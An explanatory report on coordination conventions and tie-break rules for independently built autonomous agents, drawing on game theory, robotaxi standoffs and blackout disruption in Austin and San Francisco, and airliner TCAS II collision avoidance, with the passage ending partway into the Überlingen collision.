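# How separately built autonomous agents agree on who goes first

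## What a coordination convention is and why separately built agents can lack one

Autonomous agents are machines and programs that choose their next step without waiting for a person. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software that bargains for a customer. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers mostly build and test agents in isolation, although the agents will soon have to deal with one another. In many of these encounters, only one agent can go at a time. If two vehicles enter a narrow street from opposite ends, or two drones need the same stretch of air, one has to wait. Each agent may have passed every test its maker ran and still have no way to tell which of them should wait.

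People faced this problem long before they built autonomous agents, and most of the ideas for describing it come from the philosophy of convention and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Coordination games and conventions

In a coordination game, several combinations of actions would suit everyone, and the difficulty is getting everyone to choose the same one. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gives the example of drivers on a winding two-lane road. They care little whether they keep left or right, as long as everyone does the same, because a mix would put them all in danger.

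Lewis defined an equilibrium as a combination of actions in which no agent could have done better by changing its own action alone. In a coordination equilibrium, no agent would have been better off if any single agent, itself or another, had acted differently. Everyone driving on the left is a coordination equilibrium, because one driver switching to the right would make that driver and the others worse off. For Lewis, a coordination problem is a situation in which the agents' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two coordination equilibria, each of which every agent strictly prefers to anything it could have reached by changing its own action.

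A convention is a standing solution to a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's full definition. A regularity is a convention in a group when everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. If all but one are following it, everyone must want the last one to follow it too. There must also be an incompatible regularity that people would have wanted to keep up in the same way. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

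Philosophers have since disputed nearly every clause. Tyler Burge denied that the followers of a convention need to know of any alternative. His objection fits machines well, since a robot that keeps right may contain no representation of keeping left. A looser definition is enough for artificial agents. A coordination convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it. The agent may form this expectation itself by continually predicting nearby traffic, or only the programmer who wrote the rule may hold it. Either way, the expectation needs a basis. Human drivers have one because they have spent years among other drivers who learned the same rule. Two engineering teams at rival companies have no such history, and each may have picked a workable pattern that the other has never heard of.

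Agents that keep to one side all do the same thing, but deciding who goes first requires them to do different things, which is harder when they start from the same position. Lewis's example is a telephone call that cuts out. The two speakers reconnect only if one rings and the other waits, but if they reason alike, both ring or both wait. The rule "the original caller rings back" solves the problem because both can follow it and end up in different roles. Giving different roles to agents in the same position is called symmetry breaking, and a rule that assigns those roles in advance is called a tie-break rule.

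Making the agents more intelligent does not supply the missing rule. To predict your action, I have to work out what you expect of me, which depends on what you think I expect of you. Lewis follows this chain of expectations through several stages. Two people reasoning this way can reach the same answer if they have a starting point, such as a precedent or a conspicuous difference between them. Without one, even two excellent reasoners can continue indefinitely without settling on an answer.

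### Two cars on a one-lane street

Without a convention, two agents can get stuck or collide. For example, two cars meet on a one-lane street, beside a gap that either could pull into. Each must choose to go or yield at the same moment, without signalling. If one goes and the other yields, both get through. The car that goes earns 3 points, and the car that yields earns 2 because it loses a little time. If both yield, neither moves and each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each loses 20. The table lists this car's points first.

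| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −20, −20 | 3, 2 |
| This car yields | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has two good outcomes, one for each order of passing, and both meet Lewis's stricter test. But neither car has a reason to choose one role over the other. The only equilibrium in which both cars use the same strategy is a mixed one, where each goes with the same probability *p*. In *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged the mixed equilibrium of a closely related game more plausible than the other equilibria when players share no principle for choosing between those others.

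If the other car goes with probability *p*, then going earns −20 with probability *p* and 3 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 3 − 23*p*. Yielding earns 2 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages 2*p*. In equilibrium the two averages must match. If going had the higher average, both cars would always go, and they would crash. If yielding had the higher average, both would always yield, and then either could gain by going. Setting 3 − 23*p* equal to 2*p* gives *p* = 3/25, or 0.12.

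So each car goes 12% of the time. Both yield in 77.4% of meetings (0.88 × 0.88), they pass smoothly in 21.1% (2 × 0.12 × 0.88), and they collide in 1.4% (0.12 × 0.12). Without a convention, each car averages 0.24 points per meeting. Even under the most unfair convention, the car that always gives way would get 2 points per meeting, more than eight times as much.

These figures are the same if, instead of each car choosing at random, 12% of cars always go, 88% always yield, and cars meet at random.

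The result depends on how many points each car loses in a collision. If each car loses *C* points, the same algebra gives *p* = 3/(5 + *C*), and the outcomes change as follows.

| Cost of a crash | Each car goes | Both yield | They pass | They collide | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 12% | 77.4% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.6% | 0.08% | 0.06 |
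| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0009% | 0.006 |

The worse a crash would be, the more often agents without a convention will stall. On Lewis's account, an agent should do its part in an equilibrium only if it is confident enough that the others will do theirs, and how confident it must be depends on the payoffs. Here a car should go only if it thinks the other is more than 88% likely to yield. With a crash penalty of 100, the threshold is 97%. Careful engineering treats collisions as very bad, so when nothing else settles the order, two cautiously designed robotaxis are more likely to end up stopped nose to nose.

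The model is crude because it has the cars choose once and simultaneously, while real vehicles creep forward, watch each other and can try again. Retrying does not by itself solve the problem. If the cars redrew at the same odds after every stall, they would need 4.4 draws on average to break the stall, and about one encounter in sixteen would end in a collision, although a designer who knew that the cars could redraw would choose different odds. Software can also do worse than the mixed equilibrium. Two identical programs with no random element and mirror-image views of the street must choose the same action, so they either crash or yield together every time. Yielding together every time is a deadlock, in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed.

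### What can fill the gap

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who cannot talk often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, when he asked students and colleagues to name a positive integer, with a prize only if their answers matched, they favoured 1, the smallest. On the one-lane street, the focal choice might be the car that arrived first or the one climbing the hill. The payoff table contains neither fact, and Schelling thought formal analysis could not reveal what people will find salient, any more than it could prove that a joke is funny. Engineers would therefore have to learn from evidence what stands out to another company's software.

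Focal points are also less reliable when players' payoffs differ. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that players with equal payoffs often used conspicuous labels to coordinate. When payoffs differed even minutely, the labels became much less effective and miscoordination was common. This finding applies directly to the cars on the street, since each prefers, by one point, to be the one that goes. A large and visible difference in stakes may instead help them coordinate. If one vehicle is an ambulance, both sides can see which has more to gain from going first.

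A signal that both agents can see is more dependable. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which agents tie their actions to a common random event and none gains by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. A dinner together is worth 2 to the person who prefers that restaurant and 1 to the other, and a missed meeting is worth nothing. They average two thirds of a point each if they randomize separately and 1.5 if one coin toss decides for both. On the one-lane street, a coin that both cars can see raises the average from 0.24 to 2.5, because one car always goes and the other always yields. Neither car gains by ignoring the coin, since the one assigned to wait would get −20 instead of 2 by going, and the one assigned to go would get 0 instead of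 3 by waiting.

*Correlated Equilibrium*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the everyday version, a traffic light, as a fair randomizing device. It prevents crashes and shares the waiting among drivers. It also depends on a convention, since somebody has to settle what the colours mean. W. V. Quine remarked in his foreword to Lewis's book that red could have meant "go".

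Designers can also write the convention themselves. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a building full of mobile robots, each with a different programmer. They argued that having one programmer for all the robots was unrealistic, and that relying on a supervisor or on-the-spot negotiation to resolve every conflict could overload the system. They proposed social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without communicating.

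Good laws are hard to write. The human traffic rule of giving way to whoever comes from the right soon produces deadlocks, because four robots that reach a crossing together each have another on their right, and all four wait. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied robots on a square grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first law sent every robot along one fixed snaking route through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot might travel almost 10,000 squares to reach the one just behind it. Their second law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original one. At a junction, the robot that reached the approach first enters first, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. Further rules govern movement inside the blocks between lanes.

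The second law guarantees that no two robots collide, provided that there are few robots for the size of the grid and each can sense its immediate neighbours. A trip takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The tie-break in favour of columns is arbitrary, and it works because every robot uses it. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem of finding useful laws automatically is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but they identified restricted conditions under which it becomes tractable.

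### Miscoordination and conflict

Agents can fail to cooperate for two reasons, miscoordination and conflict, which call for different remedies. Miscoordination happens when agents with nearly the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. Agents whose interests partly diverge can end up in conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict may not, since agents can also use greater ability to get more for themselves.

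The one-lane street has some of both, but mostly common interest. Going first is worth one point, while a crash leaves each car more than twenty points worse off than passing in either order. Hammond and colleagues similarly judge that, for two autonomous vehicles on one road, the harm from a collision is far greater than anything either could gain by risky overtaking. The street differs from the game known as Chicken or Hawk-Dove, in which two players who both hold back share the prize, so each always wants the other to hold back. A car that yields on the street wants the other to go, since otherwise both sit still.

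The remaining one-point advantage of going first can still cause harm. Schelling showed that a bargainer may gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. A manufacturer could program its cars never to yield and let everyone know it. Other cars would then do best to give way, and the cars that never yield would earn 3 points at every meeting instead of an average of 2.5. If a second manufacturer did the same, their cars would collide whenever they met. A tie-break rule for vehicles therefore has to be clear enough to prevent honest confusion, and it has to keep working even when a company wants its own cars to go first.

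### Meeting a stranger

Even thorough testing can fail to expose a missing convention, depending largely on which partners the agent is tested with. In self-play, developers train or test an agent with copies of itself. In cross-play, they pair it with agents that were trained or built separately. Zero-shot coordination is success with such a partner at the first meeting, with no chance to learn its habits beforehand.

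In two-player games of pure opposition, such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain result whatever the opponent does, as Hammond and colleagues explain. Coordination games offer no such guarantee. They often have many solutions that work well when all players follow the same one but fail when players follow different ones.

Agents whose conventions clash can do worse than agents with no convention. Suppose that on the one-lane street, one company's cars follow the rule "the northbound car goes first" and another's follow "the smaller car goes first". Each rule works perfectly in self-play, averaging 2.5 points per car. When a car from one company meets a car from the other, with direction and size each equally likely to fall either way, the rules agree about who goes in half the meetings. In a quarter, the first company's car is northbound and the second's is smaller,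 so both go and they collide. In the last quarter, both yield. The average is −3.75 points per car, against 0.24 for cars with no convention, which hesitate and mostly stall instead of colliding. Hammond and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving experiment with language models trained on two countries' rules.

Builders have four ways to settle which agent goes first when the agents share no history, and they often combine them. The same four are used on roads, in the air, in warehouses and in software.

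- Law: a rule that all parties adopt beforehand, whether a legislature, a standards body or a group of engineers wrote it. It needs no exchange at the moment of meeting, but it has to cover the case at hand and everyone has to have adopted the same version.
- Messages: the agents tell each other what they intend. When their goals match, one can announce its action and the rest can fit in with it. This takes time and a working channel, and it takes an interoperability standard, a published specification that lets products of different makers exchange messages and act on them in the same way.
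- A common authority: a traffic light, a controller or a central program assigns the turns. All parties have to accept it, and it has to keep up with the traffic.
- Learning: the agents adjust to each other over repeated meetings until a pattern settles. At a first meeting there is nothing yet to learn from, and where a mistake costs 20 points the lessons are expensive.

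## Robotaxis of different companies meeting on public streets

Tesla, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox all carry passengers in driverless cars on the same streets in Austin, Texas. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) reports that Tesla sent out dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on 3 September 2026. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page also lists two companies that are testing cars there and one that is mapping the streets.

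Each company writes its own driving software, and its cars have no channel for negotiating with another company's cars. Where there is no traffic light, which car goes first depends on traffic law and on what each car predicts the others will do.

### Three cars on a narrow street in Austin

In late October 2026, a video of a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab blocking one another spread. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a post on a blog about self-driving cars, Herger (2026) called it the first three-way showdown on film and mentioned earlier showdowns between two cars. A day later, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 placed the scene in Austin (*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026).

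The Chinese outlet says the video shows a white Waymo Jaguar and a box-shaped Zoox facing each other on a small street with cars parked along both sides, and the Cybercab stuck there with them. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way, and that the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its path, but repeated moves back and forth did not clear the street.

This evidence is thin. The Chinese item is a user's upload to a news portal, and neither it nor Herger's post includes a statement from any of the three companies or an account of how the standoff ended. It may have been a deadlock between algorithms, as 快科技 called it, but the cars would have looked the same to a bystander if they had been waiting for instructions from their companies' staff.

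If the person filming described the encounter correctly, the cars did not simply freeze. They may have acted like two people in a corridor who both step to the same side, then both step back. In this explanation, the Cybercab backs up, the Waymo advances but pauses because the gap is still too tight, and the Cybercab's software treats the pause as yielding. Confirming or ruling this out would require the companies' logs.

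There are better photos of the next standoff. On 3 November 2026 Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab in Austin, posted a photo of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it, and later a street-level photo showing a second Waymo close behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relayed Dowling's explanation that the first Waymo had turned right at the light "directly into the wrong lane" as the other came up from behind. The photos confirm the cars' positions, but the account of how they got there comes only from Dowling.

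The Cybercab had the legal right of way in the lane, but right-of-way rules help much less after a car has broken them. Once the first Waymo had entered the lane, one of the cars had to reverse, and the Cybercab had no room to.

Nine months earlier, an influencer posting as TslaChan had shared a video of a driverless Tesla in Austin swerving away from an oncoming Waymo. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) reported that the Waymo appeared to cross the yellow lines as it turned onto the road. Waymo did not immediately respond to the reporter. The Tesla moved out of the way in time, without any agreement between the companies.

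### Standoffs within one fleet

Cars from a single company also get stuck with one another. On 6 December 2025 a TikTok user posted a video of three Waymos blocking a steep dead-end street in San Francisco. Two of them had touched. The third was coming downhill and appeared to have stopped when it sensed them, according to KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). A man who had just driven out of his garage could not leave.

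This time Waymo confirmed the event. A spokesperson said in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) that two empty cars had made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn, and that roadside staff had driven them back to the depot. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* explains why the cars did not clear the jam themselves. When a Waymo detects abnormal force, it comes to a controlled stop while remote specialists, who can suggest a route but cannot steer the car, review its sensor data. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, the jam cleared only after an employee arrived and one car was out of the way.

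Coordination failed before the video starts, when two cars running the same software moved into the same space. The video mostly shows the stopping procedure working as Waymo intended, with a third car sensibly waiting behind.

Two other San Francisco clips are closer to a deadlock. Zhou reported that in November 2024 two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van while a third, coming the other way, had stopped partway through passing the van, with a fourth behind it. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes an undated clip, which its uploader called "10 minutes of amusement", of two Waymos repeatedly trying to edge past each other in a street wide enough for one car.

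Cars from the same company therefore do not necessarily share a convention for who goes first, and identical programs can mirror each other's moves, as on the one-lane street. They also react identically to an obstacle. In November 2026, 23 Waymos queued behind one van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, thought that the van was standing in a traffic lane and that a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. At least one of 23 human drivers would probably have crossed the line.

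InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes how about 20 driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, jammed a street in Austin in September 2023, with some ending up facing each other. Cruise blamed heavy foot and vehicle traffic. It told Electrek (2023) that its remedy was to serve a larger area so that fewer cars would gather in one place. This makes such meetings rarer but doesn't determine which car goes first when they happen.

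A single company can set a rule for which of its own cars goes first without needing other companies to agree. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that engineers can patch the software and update every vehicle in the fleet at once. If Waymo decided that the car with the lower fleet number goes first, all its cars could follow the rule the next day, but Zoox's cars would not have it.

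### What traffic law settles

Traffic law is the one convention all these companies have already adopted, and it settles who goes first in most meetings. At a four-way stop, the usual rule is that the first car to arrive goes first. If two cars on crossing roads arrive together, California's Vehicle Code requires the driver on the left to yield to the one on the right. Two cars facing each other can both go, unless one is turning left and has to wait for the other.

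The rule also works when three cars arrive together. Suppose they come from the south, the east and the north. The southern car has the eastern car on its right, and the eastern car has the northern car on its right. The northern car has no car on its right, because the western arm is empty, so it goes first, followed by the eastern car and then the southern one.

If a fourth car arrives from the west at the same moment, the result is the deadlock that Shoham and Tennenholtz described for robots. The rule lacks only a way to choose which of the four goes first, since it can handle the other three once any one has gone.

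Exact ties are rare, but right of way is also unclear when two cars' systems differ on which car arrived first. One company might count arrival from the moment the front bumper reaches the line, and another from the moment the wheels stop. If two cars arrive half a second apart, both could then calculate that they were first, or both that they were second, while following the law as their programmers understood it.

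Deciding who goes first is harder on narrow roads, but California has a clear rule for hills. Where two vehicles cannot pass each other on a slope, the one going down must yield, reversing if necessary to a place where they can pass. This breaks ties well because both drivers can see which way the road slopes and only one of them is going up. The rule would not have freed the three Waymos on their hill, because two of them had already touched and stopped.

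The law is less specific about level ground. Texas requires drivers who meet to keep right and to give each other at least half of the road or, failing that, as much of it as possible. A driver who has to cross the centre line to get around an obstruction must yield to oncoming traffic. If parked cars line only one side, the driver on that side must yield, because only that driver has to cross. On the Austin street, cars were parked on both sides, so the two cars that met head-on had the same duties and neither had priority. Britain's Highway Code is a little more specific about single-track roads. A driver with a passing place on the left should pull into it, and one with a passing place on the right should wait opposite it. This rule determines what each driver does at a given gap, but if there is a gap behind each car, the drivers still have to choose which gap to use.

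Human drivers fill these gaps themselves. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that people resolve such moments with eye contact and body language, while automated vehicles rely on rigid rules and may hesitate when several of them meet. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it is easy to see why the cues would work. A driver can wave to show who should go. A driver can also signal more forcefully by creeping forward a metre, so that the other driver sees the car is committed and holds back. The two drivers are then no longer choosing at the same time.

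Creeping forward works only if the other driver or car interprets it correctly and waits. Robotaxi companies have had years of practice at this with human drivers and far less with each other's cars. Herger made the same point about the October video, saying that robotaxis learned to cope with erratic people and now meet other robotaxis that are erratic in a different way.

The way robotaxis drive also changes from one software release to the next. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymos, long known for extreme caution, had begun making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard the moment a light turned green. A rival's software that had learned to expect cautious driving from Waymos would now mispredict what they do.

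### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Without signals to show who went first, drivers and robotaxis had to follow the rule for four-way stops.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage began, says that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the first day of the outage. But when the software has low confidence, a car may ask a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer.

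Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections until somebody answered. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

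A small overload is enough to cause this. Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The backlog grows by two a minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 11 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The real queue could have grown faster, because a stopped car holds up the cars behind it, and some of those may need help too.

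The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described this knock-on effect in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. He thought this would be difficult under a system that treats each car as independent. Smith labelled his account of the causes as speculation, but Waymo's explanation of a backlog fits one of his guesses.

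Waymo and the city broadly agree on what happened but disagree about how much disruption it caused. Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo added that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, and that not all the stops happened at traffic lights that were out. The county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

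*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of these involved more than one automated vehicle. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars themselves, while the city had records of at least four. The agency acknowledged that its records could not always separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage, and it believed that its staff had been too busy to log everything.

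Waymo has since changed the procedure. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals spike. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which lets the cars there cross with fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems, according to the SFCTA. Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

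These changes move decisions from the remote staff back to the cars. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the choice as either playing it safe, at the risk of obstructing traffic, or going through a dead light so that others can move. The confirmation requests dated from Waymo's early deployment, when there were too few cars for the requests to cause trouble. With hundreds of cars, the requests arrived together, because the cars all used the same software and were likely to become unsure under the same conditions. The changes did not end the blockages. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026.

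### Collisions between automated vehicles

The one-lane street calculation predicts that cautious cars without a convention will have standoffs and very few crashes. The prediction about crashes is hard to check. Companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Zhou found that Waymo had reported more than 1,400 between July 2021 and mid-November 2025. But the data did not distinguish crashes with human-driven vehicles from crashes with other automated ones, so finding crashes between automated vehicles means reading the individual reports.

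On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot in the Los Angeles area. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* places the collision at an intersection in West Hollywood. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560*, which does not name Serve but matches the collision in month, city and speed, describes the Waymo as turning right on a green light at 4 miles per hour. The robot was on the crosswalk, facing a steady red hand signal. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), the Waymo braked hard before the impact, neither machine was damaged, and both continued after a short pause.

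The signals had assigned the turns here, but the robot crossed out of turn even though a person was supervising it remotely. The Waymo's software had classed the robot as an inanimate object. Yielding rules apply to drivers and pedestrians, who can be expected to wait or go, whereas a car only has to avoid hitting an object. Two agents can therefore follow a convention only if each classes the other as something that might follow one.

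Waymo (2025) noted in its safety data that one federal report involves contact between two Waymos, but one was legally parked, so the cars did not have to decide who went first. NHTSA's *Report 30610-11099* describes a tight encounter with a human driver in San Francisco in May 2025. A Zoox test car slowed for an oncoming van whose trailer took up part of both lanes. The Zoox's human operator took over and stopped completely, but the van still scraped the car.

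### How rare and how costly

Nobody has published a rate for standoffs between robotaxis. Filmed standoffs are very few compared with the 450,000 paid rides a week that Waymo was giving in December 2025, according to figures Zhou cited. But video is a poor way to count standoffs, because people post the funny ones and a two-minute stall on an empty street goes unseen. InsideEVs made the fair point that a minor bump between two taxis with human drivers would never have spread as the San Francisco video did.

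The operators' best argument is their injury record. Alvarez reported that, according to Waymo's own data, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Waymo told the California commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. Banafa criticized how the cars handle each other but said the December standoff was not a "dangerous failure". This seems right for the people inside the cars, because stopping when in doubt delays them by a few minutes and may well prevent crashes.

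The points in a two-car game cover only the two cars, but on a real street most of the harm from a stall falls on the people behind them. Usually those are a few annoyed drivers, but in San Francisco they also included a patient waiting for an ambulance. In Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, and the ambulance driver had to find another route, although The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that this was not a significant hindrance. A company that counts only its own riders' delays will make its cars stop more often than the city would like.

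Meetings between robotaxis of different companies will also increase faster than the fleets grow. Waymo has about 250 cars in Austin, according to 快科技, and Alvarez reported that Tesla had more than 1,000 registered for its service across Texas by late October 2026. If both companies doubled their fleets within the same area, there would be four times as many possible Waymo-Tesla pairs and probably about four times as many meetings. Waymo can change what happens when two of its own cars meet, but the two companies would have to agree on a rule for a Waymo meeting a Tesla, or have one imposed on them. Austin cannot impose one because a 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles.

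## Airliner collision-avoidance units that choose opposite directions

Unlike the robotaxis in Austin, airliners carry a device that can agree with another company's device on who does what. Four American companies make this device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, counts at least 25,000 aircraft with TCAS II. If a Honeywell unit in one aircraft and a Garmin unit in another both detect a coming collision, one instructs its pilots to climb and the other instructs its pilots to descend. The four companies' products differ slightly but contain the same decision rules, which come from a standard that the aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE developed together.

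Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS II is a last resort that works independently of them. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "Climb, climb".

### Detecting a threat and choosing a direction

Every aircraft with TCAS II also has a transponder, a radio that broadcasts the aircraft's 24-bit address once a second and answers queries. When a TCAS unit receives another aircraft's address, it sends that aircraft a query. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude.

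The unit then estimates how soon the two aircraft could meet. Dividing the distance by the closing speed would give this time, but an aircraft that drifts in slowly could come very near before the time looked short. TCAS II therefore calculates

(*r* − *D*²/*r*) ÷ *v*

where *r* is the distance, *v* the closing speed and *D* a safety distance. The result falls to zero when the other aircraft reaches distance *D*, however slowly it got there. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, *D* is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory, and the threshold is 35 seconds. The aircraft must also be close in altitude, or on course to be. For two aircraft in level flight at these heights, this means less than 700 feet apart.

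Once the unit has found a threat, it predicts the vertical gap at the closest point if the pilots wait five seconds and then climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the gap if they descend instead. It normally picks the direction with the larger gap, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough room without doing so. It then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough room, which is often "Level off".

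TCAS II never advises a turn, because its antenna measures the other aircraft's direction poorly. EUROCONTROL gives a typical error of up to 5 degrees, with some errors above 30. At nine nautical miles, a 5-degree error would misplace the other aircraft by about 0.8 nautical miles.

### The message and the tie-break

Two units could both choose to climb, so each checks for a message from the other before choosing a direction. If no message has arrived, it picks the direction that suits the geometry of the encounter and sends a message forbidding the other aircraft to choose the same one. A unit that has chosen to climb sends "do not pass above", and the other then has to choose a downward advisory. EUROCONTROL remarks that the usual term, "coordination", may mislead because the units don't negotiate.

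This is usually enough, because the two units seldom detect the threat at the same moment. The sender repeats the message at least once a second. Under the *SADC Aviation Safety Organization Regulations*, which cover southern Africa, a received message stays binding for six seconds unless the sender cancels it, so losing one or two repeats does no harm.

If both units detect the threat at once and choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice and the other keeps its own.

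Suppose two airliners fly head-on at exactly 35,010 feet, closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Their hexadecimal addresses, invented for this example, are 3B07D2 and A4C19E. The formula reaches 35 seconds when they are 8.9 nautical miles apart. Each unit measures its own altitude to the nearest foot but receives the other's rounded to the nearest 25 feet, as 35,000. Each therefore calculates that it is 10 feet higher and chooses to climb. If both crews climbed at the same rate, the aircraft would still be at the same altitude when they met.

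Both units now send "do not pass above", and each receives a message that conflicts with its own choice. Each unit has both addresses, and the aircraft with the lower one keeps its choice. A stands for ten in base 16, so 3B07D2 is lower than A4C19E and that aircraft continues to climb. About a second later, the unit in A4C19E announces "Descend, descend NOW". Pilots have five seconds to begin responding to a first advisory and two and a half for a reversal, so neither aircraft has necessarily responded yet. The climb alone would create a gap of just over 700 feet by the time they pass, but with the other aircraft descending, the gap is about 1,400 feet.

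The address works as a tie-break, though it is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, because both sides have the number and apply it in the same way. The rule that favoured robots moving along a column works for the same reason. But no two aircraft may share an address. A unit ignores any aircraft that broadcasts the same address as its own, so a duplicate would remove the protection as well as the tie-break. EUROCONTROL mentions reports of rare cases in which aircraft flew with a wrongly programmed address.

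Aircraft seldom need the tie-break. EUROCONTROL analysed radar recordings covering 9 million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace and found 1,072 encounters that produced a resolution advisory, or about three a day. Both aircraft received one in 170 of these encounters. The recordings contain five reversals of any kind, so the tie-break would have been used at most five times, although a rotating radar could miss a reversal that came a second after the first advisory.

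### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, BFU, reconstructs the last minute. The aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet. Their collision-avoidance units chose opposite directions, as designed, instructing the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's to climb. But a controller in Zurich, unaware of these advisories, was telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. One of the crew pointed out that the unit was announcing "climb". Another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they descended.

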